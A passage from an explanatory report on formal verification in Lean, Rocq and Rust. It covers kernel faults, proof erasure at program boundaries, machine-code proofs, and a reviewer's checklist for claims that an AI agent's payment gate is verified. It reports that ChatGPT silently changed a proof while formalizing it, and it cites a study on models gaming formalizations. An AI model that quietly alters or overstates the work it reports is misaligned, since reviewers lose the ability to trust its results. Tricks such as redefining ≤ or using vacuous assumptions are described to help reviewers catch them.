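On November 20, five weeks after de Moura introduced con-leche, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a Lean library of 17 million lines. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, which has important consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog.

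Compiling somebody else's Lean files can run hidden code, so the checkers worked on an exported copy that contains the proof only as data. The copy takes up 62 gigabytes. On the day of the release, Andrew Sutherland of MIT published these results in Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*:

| Checker | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| con-leche, newest version | Accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
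| nanoda | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche and con-ron, versions shipped with Lean | Declined | |

The shipped versions declined the proof because it contains a kind of type they didn't support, not because they had found a mistake. A checker should stop at anything it can't handle, since guessing could let a false proof through. Lean4lean accepted the proof too, after Sutherland raised its step limit for five of the 175,187 files. The communities' statement the next day also listed con-ron among the checkers that had verified the proof.

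Sutherland used the AI agent Claude Code to run his checks. Nobody has to trust that agent, because he published the files and commands, and anyone with a computer that has about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the checks.

### Are stored proofs worth keeping?

The July fault revived an old dispute about how to build proof assistants. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argues that they don't need to store proofs. Isabelle's kernel can discard the steps that led to a theorem, whereas Lean keeps the whole proof term, which Paulson thinks uses a lot of memory for very little benefit. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed, and in July nanoda failed as well.

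He also blames the design for the fault itself. Systems like Lean build complicated type definitions into the kernel, where a mistake can make false statements provable. Isabelle constructs such definitions outside the kernel from a few simple axioms, which is laborious, but mistakes in the construction can't cause contradictions. Paulson acknowledges that people have found faults in Isabelle too. For anyone who cares most about soundness, he recommends the simpler systems HOL Light and HOL4, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

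De Moura's account appeared two days later and doesn't mention Paulson, but it answers him in part. The false proof depended on two separate faults, and an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected it. Nanoda also caught every fault Selsam found afterwards. Still, Selsam was looking for faults, so Paulson could reply that no independent checker had yet exposed a mistake in a proof that people were relying on.

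Paulson's criticism of the large kernel is stronger. The July fault was in the built-in type definitions he objects to, and the Lean developers are now simplifying that part of the logic. Breitner has written a tool that constructs every kind of Lean type definition from five basic ones and proves that the result follows the right rules, much as Isabelle does. Breitner and de Moura maintain that the underlying theory was sound and only the program had a mistake.

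Memory is also a problem. De Moura reports that some Lean users plan libraries of more than a billion lines, and he concedes that the current way of running external checkers won't scale to them.

But stored proofs are also safer to recheck when an untrusted AI system wrote them. People normally recheck an Isabelle proof by running the author's files again, and those files can contain code, whereas rechecking an exported Lean proof only requires reading data. Memory hardly matters for a proof as small as the one about the office's spending limit. A single command, `lake check --paranoid`, rechecks that proof with the official kernel and the four others that come with Lean.

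## From a checked proof to a running program

Breitner translated con-leche into Rust partly because his proof didn't cover Lean's compiler. Anyone who wants to run a proved program has the same problem, because the kernel checks a term, and other software then deletes the proofs and translates the rest into machine code.

### What erasure removes

Here is a small payment function in Rocq. It takes a budget, an amount and a proof that the amount fits the budget, and returns what is left.

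```coq
Definition pay (budget amount : nat)
    (fits : amount <= budget) : nat :=
  budget - amount.
```

In Rocq, calling `pay` with 500 and 200 also requires a proof that 200 ≤ 500. Nobody can call it with 500 and 2,000, because 2,000 ≤ 500 has no proof. Three steps turn `pay` into an OCaml program.

1. Rocq separates data from proofs by their types. `budget` and `amount` are numbers, so they are data. The type of `fits` is a proposition, so `fits` is a proof.
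2. Erasure removes the types and replaces every proof with a placeholder, which *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021) writes as □. The call becomes `pay 500 200 □`. This doesn't change the result, because Rocq never lets a program choose between two results by looking at a proof.
3. Extraction writes the remaining program in OCaml and drops the argument that could only ever be □.

Rocq's natural numbers are slow, so users often tell the extraction tool to replace them with OCaml's integers. Tidied up, the result is one line:

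```ocaml
let pay budget amount = max 0 (budget - amount)
```

The `max 0` is there because subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero.

If the whole program comes from Rocq, erasing the proofs loses nothing, since every call had a proof beforehand. But the code that reads a language model's output is usually hand-written. It finds a number in the text and calls `pay`, and the OCaml compiler only checks that both arguments are integers. `pay 500 2000` returns 0. If the calling code then sends the money, 2,000 euros leave the bank, and the record shows that the office has spent exactly its budget.

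Other functions lose their preconditions in the same way. `divide` required a proof that b is positive, and Lean used that proof to show that the function terminates. If compiled code calls `divide` with 17 and 0, the function keeps subtracting 0 from 17 until it runs out of memory. A `SafeState` becomes two plain numbers, so a program in another language can load a saved record with 600 euros spent out of 500 and pass it to the proved gate.

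### Testing at the boundary

The remedy is a run-time test that produces the missing evidence:

```coq
Definition pay_checked (budget amount : nat) : option nat :=
  match le_dec amount budget with
  | left fits => Some (pay budget amount fits)
  | right _   => None
  end.
```

The library function `le_dec` compares two numbers. It returns `left` with a proof that the first is at most the second, or `right` with a proof that it isn't. Its result counts as data, so erasure removes the proof inside but keeps the tag, and the tag becomes an ordinary true or false:

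```ocaml
let pay_checked budget amount =
  if amount <= budget then Some (pay budget amount) else None
```

`pay_checked 500 2000` returns `None`. Engineers can hide `pay` from the rest of the program, so hand-written code has to call the version with the test. `safeStep` already gets its proof this way.

The extracted version is still vulnerable. OCaml has no type for natural numbers, so unproved code can call `pay_checked 500 (-300)`. Since −300 is less than 500, the function returns 800, and the fraudulent credit note works again. The proof is still correct, but it covers only natural numbers. To prevent this, the outermost proved function should accept any value the calling language allows, here any integer, and check the sign itself.

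OCaml's type checker can't always provide a second check on the extracted code. Some Rocq types have no counterpart in OCaml, such as the type of a function whose argument must be a function that works on every type. As *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021) explains, the extraction tool then inserts `Obj.magic`, which makes the OCaml compiler accept an expression without checking its type. OCaml can still reject the generated code, as it did when the MetaCoq researchers first tried to extract their own type checker. They had to rewrite the Rocq definitions.

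### Classical axioms

The law of excluded middle is also safe to use in proofs that will be erased. A proof of `fits` by contradiction may contain no computation, but the program runs as before because erasure deletes the proof. Lean's standard tactics often use classical axioms, and a verified program can depend on them without any effect on its speed or output. The axioms must be consistent with the rest of the logic, because a contradiction would let people prove that 2,000 ≤ 500.

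Axioms become an obstacle when the program's data depends on them. This Lean function is a gate that decides any rule whatsoever:

```lean
open Classical in
noncomputable def allow (rule : Prop) : Bool :=
  if rule then true else false
```

The rule could even be "this program never halts". Erasure would remove the argument `rule`, so the program would have nothing to compute with. Lean cannot compile `allow`, and it accepts the definition only if it is marked `noncomputable`. The comparison in the payment gate does compile, because Lean has an algorithm for comparing two numbers.

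Rocq is more permissive. If data depends on an axiom, the extraction tool gives a warning and writes OCaml that stops with an error where the axiom's value should be. The user can replace the error with hand-written code, but then the guarantee depends on that code too.

### Faults below the proof

Lean's compiler translates programs into C and links them with a runtime, a collection of C and C++ code that manages memory and files. For speed, the runtime also replaces some of Lean's definitions with hand-written versions. The kernel checks proofs about the original definitions, and nobody has proved that the replacements agree with them.

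The string fault that Ilunga described in September 2026 was a disagreement of this kind. A low-level Lean function cuts a piece out of a string. If the piece starts at an extremely large position, the definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. Researchers at the security company Trail of Bits noticed this while testing an AI model on code review.

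A disagreement between Lean's compiled code and its ordinary evaluation made it possible to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The proof used `native_decide`, a Lean tactic that runs compiled code and accepts the answer as an axiom. Ordinary evaluation showed that a piece of data was empty, while native evaluation showed that it wasn't. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the theorem did too. Lean's command for listing a proof's axioms reveals the trick by showing an extra entry for `native_decide`.

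A reader can reject a theorem that depends on that extra axiom, but the list of axioms doesn't help with a program. A gate that cut up payee names with this function could have a proof with no suspicious axioms and still behave differently from what was proved once compiled. An ordinary invoice would never trigger the fault, but an attacker who could choose the position might. The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. The developers merged a fix for its memory-safety problem about three hours after the report and corrected the mismatch five days after it.

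A larger test gives some idea of how common such faults are. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. A Claude agent was told to attack the code, with the proofs and documentation removed so as not to reveal that it was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that try huge numbers of altered inputs, for about 19 hours. In more than 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the proved code, but it found two faults elsewhere.

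The worse one was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, because each array has a 24-byte header. Computers with 64-bit arithmetic start again from 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so the largest possible n gives this:

```
n                 2⁶⁴ − 1
n + 24            2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps around to 23
memory reserved   23 bytes
bytes to read     up to 2⁶⁴ − 1
```

The program then writes past the end of the reserved memory, which attackers can sometimes use to take control of a computer. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger the fault. Every version of Lean 4 up to that point had it, and any Lean program that lets an outsider choose the size of a read could have been exposed.

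The other fault was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP headers, which nobody had proved anything about. The header of a 156-byte file could list the size of its contents as several exabytes, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory.

The fuzzers found no memory errors in the proved code, which is encouraging, but the theorem only partly explains this result. Lean checks array accesses and manages memory automatically, so an unproved Lean program would probably have avoided most of these errors too. The round-trip theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas an attacker sends files that no legitimate compressor produced.

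### Four routes to a running program

Engineers can reduce the amount of unproved software below the proof, though each way of doing so leaves something else to trust.

| Route | What the proof covers | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary extraction, or Lean's compiler | The program as the proof assistant represents it | The extraction tool, compiler, runtime and hand-written replacements |
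| Verified extraction and compilation | The program down to assembly code | The models of the languages and processor, the linker, and any unproved part of the runtime |
| Proofs about translated Rust | The Rust source code, as translated | The translation, hand-written models of unsupported features, and the Rust compiler |
| Proofs about machine code | The instructions in the finished file | The model of the processor and operating system |

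All four also depend on the proof assistant's kernel, the hardware and the specification.

### Verified compilers

*Extracting Smart Contracts Tested and Verified in Coq* (2020) points out that the extraction tool becomes part of the trusted base, so researchers would like to verify it in Rocq itself. The MetaCoq project, now called MetaRocq, did this for erasure, proving that a program and its erased version evaluate to matching results. The CertiCoq compiler can then translate the erased program into C, and CompCert can translate the C into assembly.

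CompCert is an optimising C compiler whose developers proved in Rocq that compilation doesn't change what a program does. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recalls a 2011 study that tested CompCert with random C programs. The researchers found bugs in its front end, which had no proof at the time, but none in its verified optimisation passes.

A verified compiler must also be compiled. CompCert's developers wrote it in Rocq and use ordinary extraction to turn it into an OCaml program, so its users rely on the extraction tool and the OCaml compiler. CakeML, the verified compiler in the VeriPhy pipeline, avoids this because its developers ran it on its own source code inside the proof assistant HOL4. This produced machine code for the compiler and a proof that this code is correct.

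These theorems guarantee that compiled code behaves like the source program when its arguments have the right types, and a proof of `fits` is one of those arguments. They do not restore a lost precondition. Even a correctly compiled `pay` accepts 2,000 euros from a caller written in C, so the test at the boundary remains necessary.

### Proving production Rust

Many companies would rather keep their production code in Rust than adopt code that a proof assistant generated. AWS tests Cedar's Rust engine against Lean models of it. Aeneas, the tool Breitner used for con-ron, translates Rust into Lean, where people can replace such tests with a proof that the translation matches a simpler model.

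Here is the payment gate in Rust:

```rust
fn step(budget: u32, spent: &mut u32, amount: u32) -> bool {
    let total = *spent + amount;
    if total <= budget { *spent = total; true } else { false }
}
```

The type `u32` holds whole numbers from 0 to 4,294,967,295, and `&mut` allows the function to change `spent` in place. A tool called Charon first converts this into a simpler language that makes ownership explicit, and Aeneas translates the result into Lean. Simplified a little, it looks like this:

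```lean
def step (budget spent amount : U32) : Result (Bool × U32) := do
  let total ← spent + amount
  if total ≤ budget then ok (true, total) else ok (false, spent)
```

The Lean version is a pure function that takes the old value of `spent` and returns the new one instead of changing `spent` itself. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) explains that this is sound because Rust's ownership rules stop any other code from touching the value while the function can change it. A `Result` is `ok` with a value, `fail` if the Rust program would stop with an error, or `div` if it would run forever. The arrow continues with the sum if the addition succeeds and passes on the failure if it doesn't.

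The translation exposes a bug that the Lean gate with natural numbers could not have. Suppose the office has spent 450 of its 500 euros and the model proposes a payment of 4,294,967,200 euros. The sum is too large for a `u32`, so in a debug build the program stops with an error. In a normal release build, the sum wraps around to 354, which is less than 500, and the gate approves the payment.

Whether proving the gate correct exposes this bug depends on the theorem. An attempt to prove that `step` always returns `ok` will fail because of this input. But the theorem "if `step` returns `ok`, the new total is within the budget" is true of the faulty gate, since the translation counts the overflow as a failure. The theorems in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* are of the stronger kind, requiring a result for every permitted input. To repair the gate, we can compare `amount`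 with `budget - *spent`. If the old total is within the budget, neither that subtraction nor the later addition can overflow.

Researchers have proved that the method behind Aeneas is sound for programs in Charon's simpler language, according to *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (2026). Their proof doesn't cover the conversion from Rust into this language, the programs that carry out the translation, or the Rust compiler. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) notes that Aeneas doesn't support concurrency, raw pointers or interior mutability (changing data through a shared reference), so people have to model by hand the functions that use them. Aeneas can therefore verify the office's comparison but not the lock that stops two agents from spending the same 50 euros.

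Aeneas doesn't support floating-point arithmetic. *AutoSpec* (2026) describes an extension that maps some of Rust's number types to mathematical ones in Lean. The mapping makes mathematical algorithms much easier to reason about, but a proof about exact numbers doesn't cover rounding or overflow in the Rust program.

A mistake in a translation tool can undermine every proof that relies on it. For example, an independent analysis cited in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) found code patterns for which Hax, Cryspen's tool for translating Rust, produces output that means something different from the original. The paper avoids these patterns by verifying only simple functions with bounded loops. In February 2026, Cryspen wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code of its cryptographic libraries. The company Symbolic Software replied in its *Cryspen Series*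 (2026) that it had then looked for such bugs and found three.

### Proving the machine code

The remaining route is to prove properties of the compiled machine code itself. The compiler then doesn't have to be correct, because the proof covers whatever it produced. The source language doesn't matter either, and nobody has to rewrite old code.

The largest example is a study that Anthropic published with its partner Theorem in October 2026, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. It covers 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing widely used software. Developers had already written test programs for these libraries, each of which takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. A fuzzer runs such a program on millions of inputs and waits for a crash. Claude instead proved that no crash is possible:

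```
for every input smaller than 64 MB:
    the program exits normally, with no crash,
    memory error or failed assertion
```

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 test programs do not crash, within a formal model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. RISC-V is an open processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. Using existing tests was a clever way to avoid writing specifications, since software automatically converted each test into a theorem.

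The proofs are far too long for people to have written by hand. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total at about 180 million lines of Rocq. One parser with 391 lines of source code needed 630,000 lines of proof, or about 1,600 for each line of code, compared with 20 for seL4. A proof at this level has to follow every instruction, including those from the standard C library.

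A proof attempt fails when a program can crash, so the work also found bugs. According to OpenNET, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. These fixes may be the most useful result for people who run the libraries on other processors, because a fix in the source code helps everyone, while the proof applies only to the RISC-V version.

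The theorem covers crashes but not wrong answers. A parser that reads the German "1.000" as one euro instead of a thousand still exits normally, as does one that rejects every file. If a test program calls only some of a library's functions, the proof doesn't cover the rest. According to OpenNET, the formal models also leave out problems caused by concurrent threads, libraries loaded at run time, and faulty hardware. The researchers went beyond crashes for one program, with Claude proving that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the format.

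Most servers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, October 30, 2026) presents a proof that covers everything a Linux process does while running one x86 program, including the standard C library code. Leip believes it is the first published proof of this kind. He argues that working with machine code greatly reduces the trusted base, because the compiler no longer has to be trusted and a complete model of the instructions is smaller than one of a programming language.

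Engineers can also do without a compiler. A researcher at zkSecurity has AI agents write RISC-V assembly code directly and prove it correct in Lean. The idea comes from a 2013 paper, but the labour of writing the proofs by hand had put him off. This approach would be practical for a payment gate of a few dozen instructions, though its maintainers would have to be comfortable with assembly code.

### An interpreter for Python

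Anthropic and Theorem also verified a program that is closer to what software agents need. Agents often write Python code and run it. Running it requires an interpreter, which is one of the hardest parts to verify. Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust for a subset of Python and used Verus to prove that it meets a formal description of how the language behaves.

That description could itself be wrong, because the usual interpreter, CPython, is a large C program and not a formula. The researchers therefore ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET reports that the others were known edge cases. About 850 programs still gave different results, so a script tested in CPython may occasionally behave differently in the verified interpreter.

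This proof also has a larger trusted base than the library proofs. It applies to Rust source code, so people have to trust the Rust compiler as well as Verus and its solver. And a correct interpreter runs whatever the model has written, including a script that deletes the wrong files, unless the interpreter leaves out the functions that access files or sends each call through a gate.

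## Judging a claim that a system is verified

Suppose a supplier delivers the invoice assistant with a note that its payment gate is "formally verified in Lean". The note could be true even if the theorem limits nothing, or if payments can reach the bank without passing through the gate. A reviewer can find such problems with seven checks, in this order:

| Check | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|
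| Read the theorem and every definition it uses | The theorem limits a number that doesn't track the money |
| Build the files | Lean reports errors, or a file is missing |
| List the axioms | The list contains an unfinished proof or an axiom that the supplier added |
| Recheck with independent kernels | A kernel rejects a proof that built without errors |
| Look for assumptions that can never hold | Nobody can give an example that satisfies all of them |
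| Find what connects the proved part to the rest | The agent has its own password for the bank |
| Ask where each input comes from | A language model supplies the amount that the gate checks |

The first four checks follow the questions Kevin Buzzard posed on the Xena blog in November 2026 for anyone told that a theorem "was checked in Lean". He asks whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in the official kernel. Buzzard was writing about mathematics, so he didn't need to ask how a theorem connects to a running system.

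### Reading the theorem

Reading comes first because a worthless theorem can pass all the automatic checks. Buzzard's misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line:

```lean
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This version is false because `ℕ` includes 0, so at least no proof of it will compile. The spending limit had a similar mistake involving negative payments, but its proof still compiled.

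A reviewer should also find out which theorem the supplier has verified. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, about 38 of the Lean files don't state the main theorem of the paper they accompany. One of these files accompanies a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the file proves more, but a reader who saw it with the paper could easily assume that it proves the main theorem.

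A reader can't rely on a theorem's name to know what was proved. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can name a statement `TheRiemannHypothesis`, and that Lean lets people override its definitions of numbers and arithmetic. For famous theorems, a reader can use the statements in Mathlib, which its maintainers have checked, but no such library exists for statements about office budgets.

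The reviewer can write the statement instead and run `comparator`, the tool that Lean's manual recommends for suspect proofs. According to its Reservoir page, the reviewer supplies a list of permitted axioms and a trusted file that states the theorem without proving it. Comparator then checks whether the supplier's files prove that theorem from those axioms. For the gate, the trusted file must also define `State` and `step`, so the reviewer has to read the program too, which takes a few minutes because it is so short. By contrast, Buzzard mentions a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib.

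### Building and rechecking

The reviewer should build the files in a sandbox, in case they contain hidden code. Buzzard tried this with Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he couldn't vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory.

A Lean project can build successfully even if its proofs have gaps. In the editor, Lean puts a double tick next to a theorem even if a lemma it depends on is unfinished. The command `#print axioms step_safe` lists everything the theorem `step_safe` assumes without proof. Lean's manual names three harmless entries, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, which are standard axioms of its logic. The entry `sorryAx` means that part of the proof is missing, and the supplier needs to explain any other entry.

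Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* shows the limits of these checks with seven tiny Lean files. All seven build, though one produces a warning.

| What the file "proves" | Axiom list | Official kernel, run again | What exposes the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 4 | Empty | Accepts | There is no flaw |
| 2 + 2 = 5, from an added axiom | Names the axiom | Accepts | The axiom list |
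| 2 + 2 = 5, with an unfinished proof | `sorryAx` | Accepts | The axiom list and the warning |
| 2 + 2 = 5, in a number system that contains only 0 | Standard | Accepts | Reading the statement |
| 2 + 2 = 5, with a plus sign that adds 1 too many | Empty | Accepts | Reading the definitions |
| 1 is prime, because the definition leaves out "at least 2" | Standard | Accepts | Reading the definition |
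| 2 + 2 = 5, with the kernel's check switched off | Empty | Rejects | Rechecking |

The independent kernel nanoda also rejected the last file. It rejected the two files with improper axioms because Sonny had set it to allow only the standard ones. But it accepted the three files with bad definitions, since their proofs are valid. A supplier could use the same trick on the payment gate by redefining `≤` so that every total counts as within the budget, leaving the text of `step_safe` unchanged.

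Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a more realistic test. The website, whose pages a language model writes, applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind its own mathematical articles. Six kernels accepted all the files, including a copy of the official kernel that de Moura describes as hardened against memory corruption. Yet 13 statements in the articles were stronger than the theorems proved in the files, and the site listed 20 more for later correction. Most of those 20 described real things when the theorems covered only the files' own simplified definitions of them. Because AI agents did the reading, they may have missed other such statements.

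The axiom list that `lake check` prints can also mislead. Artificial Wasteland found that it covers everything in the export, including Lean's own library, so it shows all three standard axioms even for a theorem that uses none. `#print axioms` lists only the axioms that a given theorem uses.

Even a kernel can have faults, like the one behind the false Collatz disproof, so it makes sense to run several. But for most reviewers, an undiscovered kernel fault is a smaller risk than the three flaws in Sonny's table that only reading exposes. These flaws take no skill to create, and an honest person can introduce them by accident.

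### Assumptions that can never hold

Here is a theorem that a supplier might offer about a spending gate:

```lean
theorem budget_safe (gate : State → Nat → State)
    (undo : ∀ a b : Nat, a - b + b = a)
    (s : State) (amount : Nat) :
    (gate s amount).spent ≤ (gate s amount).budget :=
  absurd (undo 0 1) (by decide)
```

The last line of the statement is the right conclusion, but the assumption `undo` is false. With natural numbers, 0 − 1 is 0, so 0 − 1 + 1 is 1. The assumption looks true because in school algebra, subtracting a number and adding it back changes nothing. Since it is false, the theorem holds vacuously for every gate, including one that empties the account. The proof needs no extra axioms, and every kernel will accept it.

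A reviewer can test whether a theorem's assumptions can all hold at once by asking for one concrete example that satisfies them and having Lean check it. For `step_safe`, a state with a budget of 500 and 200 already spent is enough. No such example exists for `budget_safe`.

Searching for a counterexample is also useful, but it finds different mistakes. *FaithformBench* (2026) describes testing a formal statement by looking for values that make its premises true and its conclusion false. This works well on statements like the false version of Fermat's theorem, but it finds no counterexample to `budget_safe` because no values make the premises true.

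### Where reviewers have found faults

Two older studies give some idea of where to look next. In the first, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that keep data consistent across several servers. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and testing it:

| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
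|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Proved protocols | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shim layer is the code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the users. Nine of the 11 bugs found there could make servers crash or hang. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the protocols, which are hard to get right, and found none.

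One of the shim bugs is easy to imagine in an AI system. Verdi's server treated every line break as the end of a command, even one inside a user's data, so a user could put a second command inside the first and the server would run both. If the office's software sent payments to the bank as lines of text, a payee name containing a line break could add a payment that the gate hadn't checked.

Another bug affected a function that Verdi's developers had generated from proved definitions. The function was correct, but it called itself once for each missing log entry, and the proof didn't cover memory use. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory and crashed.

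The faults in the specifications and tools are harder to notice because nothing crashes. Two of the tool bugs could make IronFleet's verifier report success for an incorrect program. In Chapar, a test was supposed to check that a photo was available whenever a post about it was, but the test repeated a condition the program had just checked, so it could never fail.

The second study, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011), tested 11 compilers with randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 bugs. It found six bugs in CompCert that silently produced wrong code, all in the unproved front end. In two further cases, CompCert put too large a number into a PowerPC instruction because its formal model of the processor omitted the number's 16-bit limit. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, caught the mistake.

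CompCert's developer responded by extending the proof to more of the front end. Yang and colleagues then tested the new version for about six CPU-years and found no more wrong-code errors. They found such errors in every other compiler they tested. The attack on lean-zip in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* had a similar result 15 years later.

The results from three research prototypes and one compiler are good evidence that proofs prevent the bugs they cover, though the sample is small. Random testing is also much better at finding crashes and wrong outputs than at finding specifications that require too little.

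### Damaging the program on purpose

Fonseca and colleagues found a better way to look for missing requirements. IronFleet recognised repeated requests and carried them out only once. The researchers disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification, so the specification did not require the feature. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known this and didn't regard the feature as part of the property they were proving, but an office that relied on such a theorem might pay an invoice twice.

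They then built a tool that makes changes like this automatically, by altering conditions, blocking updates or removing statements. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may be incomplete. Three such changes to the payment gate have these effects:

| Change to `step` | Is `step_safe` still true? | Is `step_pays` still true? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay every proposal | No | Yes |
| Test `<` instead of `≤` | Yes | No |
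| Leave out the update to `spent` | Yes | No |

The last change would be disastrous if other code sent the money, because the gate would never detect that the budget was used up. Proving only `step_safe` would not rule out this change.

However, a proof can fail even when its theorem is still true. For example, `step_safe` remains true after the change from `≤` to `<`, but its old Lean proof fails because the tactic `assumption` looks for the exact formula and no longer finds it. Before concluding that a theorem detects the damage, the reviewer should have a person or an AI prover try to prove it again.

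### Tracing the connections and inputs

Most of the bugs Fonseca and colleagues found were at the boundary of the proved code, so the reviewer should follow one payment from the invoice to the bank. The running gate should come from the files the reviewer checked, and a fresh build can confirm that it does. Every program that can reach the bank should have to go through the gate. If the theorem assumes something about its inputs, the surrounding code has to test that assumption, because compilation removes the proof that a caller would otherwise have to supply.

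The theorem also treats its inputs as given, so the reviewer needs to trace each one to its source:

```
budget   settings file     Can the agent edit the file?
spent    payment record    Does it include payments in progress?
amount   parsed invoice    Does the bank receive this same number?
```

The theorem covers any amount the agent proposes, but the guarantee holds only if the agent cannot change the budget or the record and if the amount proposed is the amount that leaves the account. If a second language model extracts the amount from the agent's text and passes it to the gate, as in VeriGuard, the guarantee also depends on that model.

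A monitor's inputs are measurements, so the reviewer should ask how large their errors can be and who measured those errors. An answer checker's main input is the question, which a model may have written down incorrectly. For example, a staff roster can pass the check and still schedule someone during their holiday if the model left that holiday out of the rules.

### When an AI system wrote the specification

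Suppliers increasingly let language models translate a written policy into a formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give several examples of translations that Lean accepts but that don't match the original. In one, they gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 and asked for the same argument in Lean. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT used the correct one without mentioning the change, so the Lean proof compiled but was no evidence that the original argument was right.

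They also compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, with its Lean version. One estimate in the written proof needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't say that the written proof is wrong. Such differences matter to mathematicians who want to learn from the written argument, but a reviewer of a payment gate can ignore them because any valid proof of the right statement is good enough.

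Another of their examples is more worrying for software. It involves the Lean function `sInf`, which returns the smallest number in a set of natural numbers but returns 0 if the set is empty. Suppose an office's policy is that the agent may pay only after a manager's first approval, and a model translates this as

```
sInf approvals ≤ now
```

where `approvals` is the set of times at which a manager approved the payment. If nobody has approved it, the left side is 0 and the condition is true. A gate that pays without any approval would meet this specification.

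Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always tell whether a mathematical text has a faithful translation, even if it could solve the halting problem. This is because a text may define something, such as the smallest number with a certain property, without anybody knowing whether it exists. The result rules out a perfect translator for all of mathematics, but it is much less of an obstacle for an office, which has a few short rules and can ask the person who wrote them.

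How often models get specifications wrong depends on the task. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested three models on faulty C programs. Only a third to a half of the specifications with valid syntax were correct, or about a quarter of all attempts. More capable models wrote more specifications that the verifier could read and that made the faulty programs fail, but their specifications didn't match the requirements much more often. So a failed verification doesn't prove that the specification caught the bug.

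*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) looked for signs that two models were distorting logic problems to make them easier to prove in Lean, and found that most of their wrong answers came with faithful translations. This is somewhat reassuring, but the paper also reports that current methods can't detect every kind of unfaithful translation.

Using AI models as reviewers has had mixed results. In spring 2026, Meta announced that its AI system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with AI models doing most of the checking. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Meta counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalised, but a Lean user who went through them couldn't find any without a fatal error. Translating the Lean code back into English doesn't avoid the problem, since somebody has to check that translation too.

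A person can make the comparison more systematic by matching each phrase of the policy with a part of the formula. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) uses three verdicts for such matches: faithful, unfaithful, and undecidable because the original is ambiguous. Take the rule "The agent may spend at most 500 euros a week, and only with approved suppliers":

| Policy | Formal version | Verdict |
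|---|---|---|
| At most 500 euros | Total ≤ 500 | Faithful |
| A week | The last seven days | Undecidable |
| Only with approved suppliers | Nothing | Unfaithful |

If a week starts on Monday, the agent may spend 500 euros on Sunday and another 500 the next day, but if a week means any seven consecutive days, the second payment breaks the rule. Checking in Lean can't settle which meaning is correct, so the reviewer has to ask whoever is responsible for the policy. The missing supplier condition is easier to notice in the table than in a page of Lean.

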